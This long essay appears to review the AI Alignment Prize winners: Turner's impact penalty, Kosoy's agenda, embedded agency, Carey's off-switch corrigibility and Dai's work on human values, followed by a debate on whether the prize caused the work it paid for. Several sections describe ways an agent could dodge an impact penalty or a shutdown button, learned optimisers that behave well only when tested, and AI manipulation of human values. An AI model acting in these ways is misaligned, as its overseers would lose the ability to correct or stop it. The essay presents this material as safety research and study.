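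No computer could run through every computable goal. The post that won in round four, *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, introduced a paper with a simpler version. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced the agent's reward with

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

- s is the present state, a is the action under consideration, and ∅ is doing nothing.
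- R is the reward function the designers wrote, which may be wrong.
- Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect under the i-th auxiliary goal if it took action a now and pursued that goal as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for slightly less.
- The sums run over all the auxiliary goals, and the one in the denominator stops the penalty from depending on the units in which the goals are measured.
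- λ sets how much the penalty matters.

The designers choose the auxiliary goals, which don't need to include the goal people actually want the agent to pursue. Turner told Daniel Filan in a 2021 AXRP interview that the agent could preserve its ability to pursue that goal later without knowing what it was.

### A small example

In a simple example, a robot stands in the top left square of a grid with two rows and three columns. Its target is the top right square, and a vase stands between them. The bottom row is empty. The robot earns 1 for reaching the target and loses 0.05 for each move. The direct route takes two moves and earns 0.90, but it breaks the vase. The route along the bottom row takes four moves and earns 0.80.

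The example also includes two auxiliary goals, each worth 1. One is to visit the bottom left corner, and the other is to water the flowers in the vase. We can keep the numbers simple by assuming there is plenty of time and later rewards count in full.

| First move | Corner goal | Flower goal | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Down, to start the long way | 1 | 1 | 0 |
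| Right, through the vase | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The values for doing nothing add up to 2. With λ = 0.67, the default Turner and his co-authors used, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.67 × 1/2, or about 0.34. The short way is then worth about 0.56 and the long way still 0.80, so the robot takes the long way, as it would with any λ above 0.2.

Neither goal includes a rule against breaking vases. But if the flower goal were replaced with the goal of visiting the bottom right corner, the penalty would disappear and the robot would break the vase. In practice, later rewards count for less, so every step changes the values slightly by bringing some places nearer and others farther away. If the agent discounts the future heavily, ordinary movement incurs a large penalty.

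### Tests in gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. They generated 30 auxiliary goals at random for each trial.

The researchers compared AUP with an agent that had no penalty and with *relative reachability*, a method by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues in which the agent tries to keep many states of the world within reach. They also changed AUP one feature at a time. *Impact Regularization*, an Alignment Forum reference entry, describes relative reachability and AUP as the two main approaches in the field.

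| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, planning ahead | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, learning without a model of the world | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, penalising losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
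| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Five random goals were enough in the crate world. The researchers would have expected to need an enormous number if the ability to pursue one goal had little to do with the ability to pursue another. The comparison with relative reachability is less impressive than it looks, because they expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it penalised gains and compared each action with doing nothing at that step. The planning agents also had perfect models of very small worlds. The version of the paper Turner entered for the prize reported only 14 successes in 20 on the crate task, which he thought was low, and he later updated the paper.

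### Tests in SafeLife

*SafeLife*, a set of test environments based on Conway's Game of Life, has billions of states, compared with dozens in a gridworld. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) warned that AUP and relative reachability needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

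About six months later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP there with a single auxiliary goal. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward, then trained on its real task with the AUP penalty for 3.9 million more.

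The main baseline was PPO, a standard learning algorithm, without a penalty. The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed patterns of green cells, which did not affect its reward.

| Task | Side effects, compared with PPO | Reward, compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
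| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Another baseline penalised any difference from the starting state. It disturbed fewer green cells than AUP in the second and third tasks, where little changes unless the agent changes it, but it earned less reward. In the fourth task, where the environment changes by itself, it usually wandered about and earned nothing. This result is the best evidence for AUP, because real environments also change by themselves.

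In a separate set of runs on the first task, AUP earned 98 per cent as much reward as PPO but still caused just over half as many side effects. Replacing the learned auxiliary reward with a random one worked well only in the fourth task. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving. In the main comparison, they tested each agent on the levels it had trained on. When they trained AUP on more levels, its side effects tended to increase but stayed below PPO's.

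### What should the agent compare itself with?

Each obvious baseline for measuring side effects leads to a different kind of bad behaviour. An agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to stop a clock. An agent that compares the world with one in which it had never acted may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back. A reader also objected that if the agent really did nothing, its programmers would start investigating why. Another reader had made the same objection to Everitt and Hutter's default policy.

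Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment keeps the agent from putting the vase back, but it can miss delayed effects. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and each later step counts for 0.996 of the one before. The goal is worth 250 if the agent disables its off-switch now, and 249 if it does nothing now, because it could still disable the switch at the next step. The measured change is only 1, although being switched off would reduce the goal's value by the full 250.

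To correct this, the planning agents simulated doing nothing for several more steps before comparing the values. By then the agent is off in one branch, so the penalty is large. This requires a model that predicts far enough ahead. The learning agent in the table lacked one and therefore failed the off-switch test.

### Can an agent get round the penalty?

The original post already listed several ways an agent could avoid the penalty. It could build a device that detects which goal it is pursuing and shows it whatever that goal rewards, so that every auxiliary goal stays equally attainable whatever else the agent does. It could also delay its impact until after the period the penalty covers. Turner proposed forbidding any action that doesn't make the agent's main goal more attainable than doing nothing would. This rule would forbid building the device, because building it doesn't advance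 the main goal.

A reader of Turner's post described the disagreement well. Turner answered each worrying example with another part of the design, but the reader saw no reason to think that the parts together captured the idea of impact, and so expected more such examples. It seems right to ask for an argument that covers every case when a safeguard is meant to hold against an agent much cleverer than its designers.

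Other objections were about harm that the auxiliary goals miss. One reader imagined a helper that kills everyone and replaces them with robots that behave as the people would have. If the auxiliary goals are all about how people behave, none of them becomes harder to achieve. Another imagined an agent that builds a powerful assistant to pursue its main goal and designs it to switch to an auxiliary goal on request.

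Turner's main answer was that the content of the auxiliary goals hardly matters, because power helps with nearly all of them. An agent that seized control would become better able to achieve almost any goal, and would be penalized for it. The crate world, where five random goals were enough, gives this some support. But the argument uses the agent's ability to achieve goals as a proxy for people's ability to achieve theirs, and the robots are a case where that proxy fails.

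Several readers worried instead that the agent would be useless. One noted that a penalty of 1.01 for every action would satisfy nearly all of Turner's published criteria for an impact measure, although the agent would never do anything. Another pointed out that an agent can't tell from the penalty whether to respect its off button or remove it as an obstacle. Turner suggested starting with a tiny budget N and raising it until the agent became useful. He granted Abram's point that greedy people would be tempted to keep raising it, but knew of no automatic way to find a safe level.

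### Turner's later view and the standing of impact measures

About a year after the original post, Turner wrote in a review that it had explained the main ideas badly. He was writing a new series, *Reframing Impact*, to correct this. By then he thought power-seeking was the worst feature of agents with goals, and he preferred a version of AUP that penalizes the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal, so the designers don't have to choose auxiliary goals. He later included his work on AUP in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

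Turner notes on his site, TurnTrout, that he no longer endorses his list of criteria. The site's copy of the winning post carries a warning that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals. He now thinks that rewards shape a system's habits during training but don't necessarily make the system seek rewards.

If he is right, his results about what a perfect maximiser would do reveal little about a trained neural network. This objection affects the SafeLife results less, because they come from the behaviour of trained agents. The older view of AI systems as maximisers may still fit some of them, since the later versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested did side more with their grader.

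By 2026 impact measures seem to have been a minor line of research, but work on them continued. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) starts from AUP's formula but lets designers replace the Q-values with any scoring function. It also adjusts λ while the system runs, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for keeping errors below a chosen rate. This gives a guarantee about how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

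That sets the penalty's strength in a more disciplined way than raising N by hand. But limiting the long-run rate of bad outcomes is most useful when each one is small enough to recover from, and Turner had hoped to prevent irreversible ones.

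## Research agendas and human limits in rounds three and four

Turner's impact measures work best when the agent has a good model of the world. Vanessa Kosoy won $7,500 in July 2018, and Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant shared the same sum in January 2019, for work on how an agent can reason about the larger world it is part of. In the last round, Ryan Carey won $2,500 for writing about agents that let people switch them off, and Wei Dai won $2,500 for writing about people whose values may be unreliable.

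### Alignment as a set of theorems

Kosoy's "The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda" explains why she wanted theorems, though it contains no new ones. People may get only one chance to build a superintelligent system safely. They can test weaker systems first, but without a theory they won't know whether the results carry over to a stronger one. A proof may rest on false assumptions, but people can examine them. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, compared this limit of proofs with computer security, where a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password.

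The theorems she had in mind were mainly regret bounds, which limit how much reward an agent loses by not knowing its environment in advance. If the reward in the theorem is what people really want, a regret bound is also an alignment guarantee. This would be trivial if designers could give the agent the right reward, but in some of Kosoy's earlier work the agent never saw the reward and had to learn what to do from a human advisor.

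The judges had particularly liked her explanation of why she chose her problems, which starts with the faults of Hutter's AIXI. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, including ones with traps, so nobody can prove a useful regret bound for it. It also assumes that nothing outside can alter its program. And it can't consider a world that contains another AIXI, because no computer can run AIXI. More realistic agents have a similar problem, because an agent's hypotheses have to be simpler than the agent, while the world is more complicated than the agent.

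An agent without these faults would still have to learn what people value. Watching them isn't enough, because people can only demonstrate preferences they are able to satisfy. Kosoy imagined turning down a $100 bet on a chess game against Garry Kasparov. An AI system that could beat Kasparov wouldn't know whether she was afraid of losing, didn't want the money or objected to chess. She proposed a protocol in which the system can also give people advice and see which suggestions they adopt. This should reveal more, because people can often recognise a good solution they couldn't have found themselves.

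Kosoy also wanted protection against "daemons", hostile agents that an AI system might simulate while reasoning. Christiano had described a scenario in which a distant superintelligence simulates the system's surroundings, so that the system thinks it is probably in the simulation and does what the simulator wants. Kosoy proposed that the system hand control to its advisor whenever the difference between the simulation and Earth matters. If the advisor then behaves like someone on Earth, the system can rule out the simulation. She warned that this might fail if the system initially considered the simulation overwhelmingly more likely.

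Her last topic was self-improvement. She suggested treating any change to the system's own code as a possible trap. The advisor would have to read an explanation and approve the change.

### Incomplete models and the agenda in 2026

Kosoy proposed *incomplete models* to deal with a world more complicated than the agent. These models leave some probabilities unspecified, whereas an ordinary hypothesis gives a probability for everything that might happen. Each incomplete model therefore corresponds to a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst distribution in the set.

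Suppose a cleaning robot's hypothesis is that a mop will get between 60 and 80 per cent of the floor clean and a vacuum between 50 and 95 per cent, but says nothing about what determines the result. The robot chooses the mop, which guarantees 60. In general, the value of a hypothesis h is

V(h) = max over actions x of [ min over P in h(x) of E_P(reward) ]

where h(x) is the set of distributions that h allows after action x. The agent doesn't know at first which hypothesis is true. Its regret after T rounds is

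regret = T × V(true hypothesis) − expected total reward

If the robot's hypothesis is true, low regret means averaging close to 60 or better. The robot doesn't have to match someone who knew each morning which tool would work best.

Starting in 2020, Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed this idea under the name *infra-Bayesianism*. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proved regret bounds for *bandits*, problems in which an agent chooses repeatedly but never has to plan ahead. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the theory to a more general setting.

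Neither the 2018 essay nor the 2024 bounds showed that a computer could run such an agent in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case in which a computer can. The simpler of their two algorithms keeps a record of the average outcomes it has learned are possible. It picks the action with the best worst case in that record, repeats the action many times and averages the results. If the average falls outside the record, the algorithm enlarges the record. The record may never cover everything an adversary could do, but possibilities that the adversary never uses can't reduce the algorithm's reward.

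This algorithm's regret grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the number of rounds. The better algorithm's regret grows roughly as the square root, and no algorithm can do much better than that. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the first loses 10,000 rounds' worth of reward and the second loses 1,000.

Kosoy had recommended this order of work in 2018, first finding out whether an agent has enough information to learn and then whether it can do the computation. But the efficient algorithm covers only a narrow case, in which rewards are linear, the sets of actions and outcomes are balls, and the agent's actions don't affect later rounds. Kosoy and Pathak, who call their result "a small step", also showed that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for them almost certainly doesn't exist.

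The agenda has grown from one person's project into a small research programme. Two members of CORAL, an organisation for research on computationally limited rational agents, wrote the 2026 paper. Another organisation, ALTER, announced a prize for work on the agenda, and Kosoy's *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment researchers* (2025) cover the background that newcomers need. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the agenda and extends the approach beyond bandits. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that most of the work still lay ahead and that she couldn't say whether a solution would arrive in time. That still seems right, since the danger she described comes from agents that plan, and the 2026 proofs don't cover such agents.

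### What a guarantee has to assume

Jessica Taylor, who had proposed quantilization, pointed out that an advisor who didn't understand nuclear reactors couldn't judge the AI system's plans for building one. Kosoy suggested that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning and added the idea to her essay. The system would have to keep the diary in the same way. Since the advisor would never build a reactor without reading an explanation of it, the system wouldn't either.

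Traps cause a deeper difficulty. In the comments, Kosoy described a panel with two buttons, one of which sends you to heaven and the other to hell. You can't find out which is which without pressing one, and if you wait longer than a minute you go to hell anyway. No agent can do well in both possible worlds, so any theorem that guarantees low regret has to exclude at least one of them. Kosoy hoped to justify such an exclusion by assuming a favourable world, where people usually learn enough from safer experience to recognise a trap before they reach it.

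A reader objected that people had avoided nuclear war by thinking about it, and could hardly test theories of deterrence by starting wars. For decisions on this scale, the reader preferred an agent with well-chosen initial beliefs, even without a guarantee of low regret. Kosoy replied that learning, as she meant it, didn't require trying everything. She also thought an agent that relied on its initial beliefs could be needlessly timid. If it began by suspecting that lifting its left arm would send it to hell, it would never lift the arm and never find out that it was wrong.

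Her reply explains why a theory of intelligence needs some optimism, but it doesn't show that this optimism is safe. A guarantee that covers only favourable worlds is useful only if ours is one of them, which the reader didn't expect. Kosoy still listed traps among the agenda's unsolved problems in 2023.

### Embedded agency

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) is the paper version of the illustrated posts that won in round four. It compares two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. He can keep a model of the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game can change his brain. Emmy acts in the real world, which is much bigger than she is and made of the same material. Theories of rational choice mostly describe agents like Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant divided Emmy's difficulties into four problems.

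**Decision theory.** To choose well, Emmy has to work out what would happen if she acted differently, even though she is a physical system that will do only one thing. In the "five-and-ten" puzzle, an agent that knows its own program can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It looks for a proof of what each choice would give it. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 would give it more, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

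If the agent proved the statement "if I take the $5 I get 5, and if I take the $10 I get 0", it would take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself, so with enough time to search, the agent can find the proof and take the $5.

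Making the agent occasionally act at random would keep it from being certain of its choice. But an action may have different results when the agent takes it at random, for example if others can read its program and respond to its reasons. Researchers have learned more about which choices existing learning algorithms settle on in Newcomb's problem and similar cases, but they still don't agree on what "if I acted differently" should mean.

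**Embedded world-models.** Emmy's model of the world has to fit inside her head, so the true description of the world is never among her hypotheses. Suppose, for example, that a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads two times in three or one time in three. The agent starts with even odds, and every head doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis while every tail halves them. Once heads are ten ahead, the agent gives odds of 1,024 to 1 for a false hypothesis. If it keeps tossing, tails will eventually be ten ahead and it will be just as sure of the other false hypothesis, and it will keep switching between the two forever.

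Kosoy's incomplete models are the clearest progress on this problem. An agent that could consider "heads comes up between 40 and 60 per cent of the time" would have a true hypothesis, even if it never learned the exact figure. The problem is harder when agents model each other. The strategy that does well against every strategy on a list may not be on the list, so two such agents can't both include the other among their hypotheses. A partial solution gives all the agents the same imaginary device, a "reflective oracle", which answers questions about what they will do. Kosoy and Pathak say the general problem is still open.

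**Robust delegation.** Emmy will learn and improve herself, and she needs to be sure that her later self will still pursue her goals. Suppose she takes only actions she can prove are safe, and wants to build a faster successor with the same rule and axioms. She can't check its future proofs one by one, so she needs to know that whatever it proves is true. But if she could prove this for every statement from her axioms, then by Löb's theorem she could prove every statement, including that 2 + 2 = 5. She could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could trust only a still weaker one.

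Logical induction, the MIRI theory that Zhu had praised, helps by letting an agent trust its later beliefs without proving them correct. Demski and Garrabrant also counted Goodhart's law as part of this problem, because anyone who delegates a task has to describe the goal. Researchers have made more measurable progress on Goodhart's law. For example, Gao and colleagues fitted curves to over-optimised rewards.

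**Subsystem alignment.** Emmy may create other optimisers while solving a problem, perhaps without intending to, and they may have goals of their own. Suppose designers search through many programs for one that steers a robot to its charger, and every charger in the test rooms is under a green lamp. A program that looks for chargers and one that looks for green lamps both get perfect scores. In a building where green lamps mark the fire exits, the second program steers the robot outside. A program with an unrelated goal could also get a perfect score if it could tell that it was being tested.

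This problem has probably influenced later research the most. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others named such inner optimisers "mesa-optimizers" and analysed when training might produce them. Højmark and colleagues' experiments on reward-seeking deal with a similar question.

Nobody builds AI systems that choose between banknotes by searching for proofs, which is an obvious objection to the whole survey. Demski and Garrabrant agreed, and said they weren't predicting failures of this kind. They thought that if the standard concepts of agency failed in such simple cases, the concepts were probably wrong, and people who relied on them wouldn't understand the systems they built. This is a good reason to study the puzzles, but it makes the work hard to assess, because almost no result from a real system would count against it. The fourth problem is an exception, since researchers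 can look for unintended goals in trained networks.

### Three problems with an off switch

In the cleaning robot's case, the designers had to stop it from avoiding its off switch. Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah had proposed a way to do this that Ryan Carey (2018), in *Addressing three problems with counterfactual corrigibility*, set out to repair. An AI system makes chairs and has a shutdown button. It chooses the policy π with the highest score, where

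score(π) = a × E[U_pressed | do(pressed), π] + (1 − a) × E[U_unpressed | do(unpressed), π]

U_unpressed is the number of chairs, and U_pressed is 0 if the system shuts down and negative if it doesn't. As in Oesterheld's paper on approval-directed agents, "do" means that someone sets the button's state from outside. The system therefore plans for both cases, and the policy "make chairs, but shut down if someone presses the button" does well in each. The system has no reason to influence the button, because its actions don't change the weight a.

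The fixed weight also leads to bad bets, the first problem Carey describes. Suppose the button switches the system from making chairs to making tables, which takes just as many resources. When a person puts a finger on the button, they press it 99 per cent of the time. Someone then offers the system a coupon worth $1 if the button stays unpressed. The coupon's expected value is about one cent, but if *a* is one half, the system will pay up to 50 cents for it. Other agents could take its resources by repeatedly offering it such bets.

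The second problem is about backstops, which are other ways of stopping the system if the button fails. When a finger is on the button, the system still gives half its weight to the case in which the button doesn't go down, perhaps because it has jammed. In that case the person would try to take the system apart, and if they succeeded, it couldn't make any more chairs, so the system has a reason to put a lot of resources into defending itself.

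Carey's first repair addresses both problems. It replaces the fixed weight with the probability the system would give to a press, after seeing the finger, if it were following some other fixed policy. The coupon is then worth about a cent to the system, and the jammed button gets only 1 per cent of the weight. Because the other policy is fixed, the system still can't gain by changing the probability.

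But this creates the third problem, overconfidence. A system with a faulty model could become certain that nobody will press the button, and then it would have no reason to obey a press. Carey considered this fatal, because people need the button most when the system is malfunctioning. The second repair mixes the two approaches. The system mostly uses its own probabilities but always keeps some minimum weight on the case in which someone presses the button, so it can never rule out a shutdown, though it can still learn that one is certain.

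| Weight on the pressed case | Bad bets | Defending against backstops | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Yes | Yes | No |
| The system's own probability | Not of this kind | Very little | Yes |
| Its own probability, with a minimum | Fewer | Very little | No |

The system can still make bad bets. If the minimum probability of a press is set at 10 per cent, a system that is rightly sure nobody will press the button will pay about 10 cents for a coupon that pays $1 only if the button is pressed, and is therefore worthless. Carey thought this was unavoidable for any system that always gives some weight to being shut down. The problem matters little when shutting down takes few resources, because the system already has what it needs. For an alternative that takes many resources, such as making tables, Carey recommended leaving out the minimum.

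Carey admitted other weaknesses. The designers need a diagram of what causes what, which the system may not use in its own reasoning. The system might also take a person apart to learn the state of the button. He expected more problems to emerge, because every proposal in this area seemed to have some that nobody noticed at first.

A more general objection is that this kind of formal work has little to do with the AI systems people actually build. A commenter under *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argued that problems like these "basically don't matter" for agents based on language models, and doubted that anyone would catch Claude Sonnet 4.5 hacking Anthropic to avoid its own retirement. But the post is about superintelligence, and the behavior of a model that can't defeat its developer is little evidence of how one that could would behave. Højmark and colleagues also did not find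 that models always do what their overseers want. Still, nobody trains a language model by writing down utilities for a pressed and an unpressed button, so Carey's formulas would need substantial adaptation to apply to one.

Few people seem to have built directly on the post. Its page on the AI Alignment Forum lists only three later posts that mention it: the announcement of its prize and two newsletter issues. Carey returned to the subject in a 2023 paper with Tom Everitt, which defined a form of corrigibility and analysed several earlier algorithms for human control.

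### Human values outside familiar conditions

Dai, who had written about decision theory on LessWrong for years, won for two posts, "Three AI Safety Related Ideas" and "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety". Carey could assume that the person at the button knows when to press it, but Dai doubted that people's judgement would stay reliable once they had powerful AI systems to help them.

Dai pointed out that people might be as vulnerable to adversarial examples as the neural networks Slepnev had warned about. Evolution and upbringing shaped human values in a narrow range of conditions, and outside that range people's judgements may be close to random. An AI system that sincerely tries to help could take its user there by accident. It might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking can adapt, or invent something far more addictive than video games. If someone asks it to find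 what they would like most, it in effect searches for whatever triggers their approval, the same way researchers find adversarial examples. It could even produce a moral argument that is wrong but almost impossible to resist.

Other people's systems could change someone's values on purpose. Dai thought that attackers would have an advantage, because an attacking system can easily check whether it has changed the person's values. A defending system has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to define the difference. People could block all outside messages, but then they would learn nothing from anyone else. Those who are already sure of their values would lose the least by doing this, so Dai expected people with simple goals to have an advantage over people with complicated values and moral doubts.

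Dai also worried that AI systems would speed up some kinds of thinking more than others. In one example, a world without nuclear weapons gets an aligned AI system that is excellent at designing them and only slightly better than people at everything else. Nobody wants the weapons, but if several countries have the system, they will probably develop nuclear weapons sooner. He feared that technology might advance faster than philosophy in the same way.

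In one of his proposals, an AI system would ultimately serve idealised humans, such as simulated people living in a safe, supportive environment where nobody can manipulate them. Running the simulation would take too much computing power at first, so the system would begin by learning from real people, whose wishes would be a good guide to what the idealised ones would want. If the real people became corrupted, the system could later stop relying on them.

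Rohin Shah, who wrote the newsletter that summarised the posts, doubted that sheltered people would judge well. He gave the example of the writer Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was acceptable until he underwent it. Dai answered that the idealised people could also choose to have such experiences once they were ready, and Shah accepted this. But Dai acknowledged that a system meant to outgrow its dependence on real people would also have to resist their attempts to change its final goal. If the designers had described the idealised humans wrongly, nobody could correct the mistake, which is the situation in which Carey wanted a button that works.

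Another reader asked how someone's values could be wrong, since an aligned system is supposed to follow them. Dai replied that a person's reactions to situations far outside their experience may be more like noise than like values, and that it didn't seem right to maximise noise. Armstrong had started from a similar view of human preferences. Dai's answer is plausible, but it leaves open who decides which reactions count as values and which as noise.

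Shah's objection to the comparison with neural networks was probably the strongest. He argued that adversarial examples fool networks on inputs very close to their training data, while human reasoning has worked well in conditions quite unlike those in which it evolved. Dai granted that people can check their instincts and their reasoning against each other, but he thought a powerful system could defeat both. He cited cults and Nazism as examples of how far ordinary human persuaders had already got.

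Slepnev, who helped award the prize, disagreed. He thought that reflection was the dangerous part and instinct the safety check, because a person's gut can object when a grand theory calls for killing a whole class of people. Dai asked him to imagine a computer game in which creatures that seem conscious have evolved by accident. He asked whether it would be all right to switch the game off, whether saving it first would help if nobody would ever restart it, and whether it would matter if an identical copy were running elsewhere. People have no experience of such cases to guide their instincts, and leaving the game on could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere. Dai later suggested using instinct and reflection to check each other.

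Dai was surprised that researchers who knew about these failures in machines had said so little about them in people. A commenter who was apparently Christiano agreed that the problem existed, but thought the solutions would be quite different from those for neural networks. He preferred to keep working on systems that try to do what their users want. Shah suspected that many researchers expected to leave the problem to later, more capable AI systems. That would work only if those systems hadn't already influenced the people asking them for help.

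The top four posts on the AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page are all by Dai, including "Morality is Scary", which he wrote about three years after the prize. The page also includes some work by others, such as a post on how people and AI systems can share the job of overseeing AI. Other researchers may have worked on parts of the problem under different names, but few seem to have taken it up as he framed it.

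## Whether the prize caused the work it paid for

When Mowshowitz and Slepnev opened the first round, they said they wanted to encourage "more and better work" on alignment. In April 2018 they gave the top prize to a 67-page paper by Everitt and Hutter, although entrants had only eleven weeks to write. A reader of the prize announcement objected that the paper was already under way and just happened to come out during the competition. The reader couldn't see the point of rewarding it if the goal was to stimulate work that would not otherwise have happened.

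The reader was probably right about the paper, which built on reward corruption research that Everitt and others had published in 2017. Everitt thanked the organisers in the same thread and wrote that recognition mattered more than the money. He did not say when he and Hutter had started writing.

### Should a prize pay only for new work?

Christiano almost certainly wrote one of the replies, because its author spoke of keeping any money the prize didn't pay out, and the announcement named no other funder. He wanted good alignment work to get consistent funding and the people who did it to have plenty of money. Refusing to pay for work that would have happened anyway would "save" money only by leaving it with him instead of a researcher. This is a fair answer if he would otherwise have kept the money. But he had also been funding independent researchers, and at his 2017 rate of $10,000 a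 month, Everitt and Hutter's $5,000 would have paid for another two weeks of research.

His second argument was about honesty. If the judges paid only for work the prize had caused, every winner would need a plausible story about how it had done so, and it would become very hard to find out which stories were true. He expected this even if the judges excluded only the obvious cases, and he already wished there were less social pressure of this kind.

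Such a rule would have given Garrabrant a reason to keep quiet about earlier work. When he submitted his first entry, a post on Goodhart's law, he told the judges about an earlier post of his on the same subject, in case they wanted to count only what he had done since November. The earlier post had one category fewer, no names for the categories, fewer examples and nothing about mitigation. He could be this candid because the judges weren't trying to deduct old work.

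Another commenter thought one of the prize's goals was to make useful AI safety work more prestigious. For that purpose it doesn't matter whether the prize motivated the winners, but people have to trust that the judges choose mainly for usefulness. A prize that passed over the best paper because its authors had started too early would lose some of that trust.

Another commenter thought a prize should reward output, without a separate test of whether the output would have happened anyway, and compared the problem to training a forecaster. Forecasters are well calibrated if it rains on 80 per cent of the days to which they give an 80 per cent chance of rain. In a town where it rains on half the days, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by saying "50 per cent" every morning, but that forecast is useless. It is better to reward the *log score*, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster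 gave to what actually happened. Saying 50 per cent every day scores an average of −0.69. A forecaster who predicts the weather correctly four days in five, but always claims to be 90 per cent sure, scores −0.54. Claiming 80 per cent would raise that to −0.50, so the log score already rewards better calibration without a separate test for it.

The comparison is a good guide to choosing winners, since an essay that exists only because of a prize may still be bad. It is less useful to a funder deciding whether to run a prize at all, who needs to know how much total output has risen.

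Another commenter thought an ideal prize would select for both usefulness and counterfactual effect. They suggested spending an hour or two looking for a way to do this, and rewarding quality if nobody found one. When one of the organisers asked how to word a rule, the original objector didn't seem to want one either. They accepted that many cases were hard to judge, but thought this paper wasn't one of them. Leaving the decision to the judges would still have given authors a reason to hide early drafts.

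### What entrants and others said

After the first round, someone asked whether the winners would have written their entries anyway. Garrabrant replied that "Goodhart Taxonomy" had been 20 per cent written for months and that he would probably not have finished it without the prize. He also thought writing it had started him writing in public and had caused his later posts. If so, the $5,000 prize he won in January 2018 also helped bring about the four posts that won him $4,000 in April.

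Garrabrant wrote this while the second round was open, and he later entered that round, so he had some reason to please the organisers. But his earlier disclaimer makes his account easier to believe, because in it he pointed out the part of his work that the prize could not have caused. Together, his two statements suggest that he already had most of the idea and that the prize got him to finish it and explain it properly.

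Kosoy made a similar statement in January 2019, in the comments on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's last announcement. She said that without the prize she probably would not have written her essay on the learning-theoretic agenda, or would have written it much later. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, partly for objective reasons and partly because of what motivated her, but an essay without them had seemed suitable for this prize. In hindsight, she thought she was right to write it regardless of the prize.

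This is probably the best evidence that the prize caused something valuable. Kosoy had no further round to win, and she gave a specific reason that fits her other work. The prize seems to have changed what she was willing to publish, and other researchers have since built on the agenda. It probably didn't change what she was researching, since she had been proving theorems of this kind before it opened.

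Other entrants described smaller effects. One first-round entrant had been thinking about the idea in "Friendly AI via Agency Sustainment" for several months, and wrote that the competition had prompted them to refine it and write it down. Another person was already working on something that would probably qualify for round two. They planned to rush a little to meet the deadline and called this "prize working as intended". Rushing may also make the work worse.

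One reader said that the prize had spurred them to put real effort into alignment for the first time, and was confident that the money wasn't the reason. They guessed that the prize showed amateurs that "Serious Real Researchers" wanted to hear from them. They had forgotten the original announcement almost as soon as they read it, and thought of entering only when they saw the list of winners, possibly because they had once argued with one of the winners on LessWrong and regarded that person as an equal. This fits Raemon's worry that amateurs wouldn't know whether the prize was for them. It also suggests that a prize can attract newcomers by honouring people who seem ordinary, which conflicts with making it as prestigious as possible.

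In 2019 a commenter estimated that about 30 people would not have tried to contribute without the prize, by subtracting the number of entries in the last round from the number in the first. This is a very rough guess, because some of the people who stopped entering may have been professionals and some newcomers may have continued. The commenter had felt discouraged in the second round and would probably have given up if the prize had been their only motivation.

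Some people reported no effect. One had considered writing more to compete for the money but "ultimately didn't do any more (counterfactual) work". Two others regretted that the prize was ending. One had not finished an entry by the last deadline and had been looking forward to the next round. The other, a doctoral student, had hoped that some recognition and a little money would help to get future work "out the door". The prize may therefore have prompted some writing that people had less reason to finish after the prize ended.

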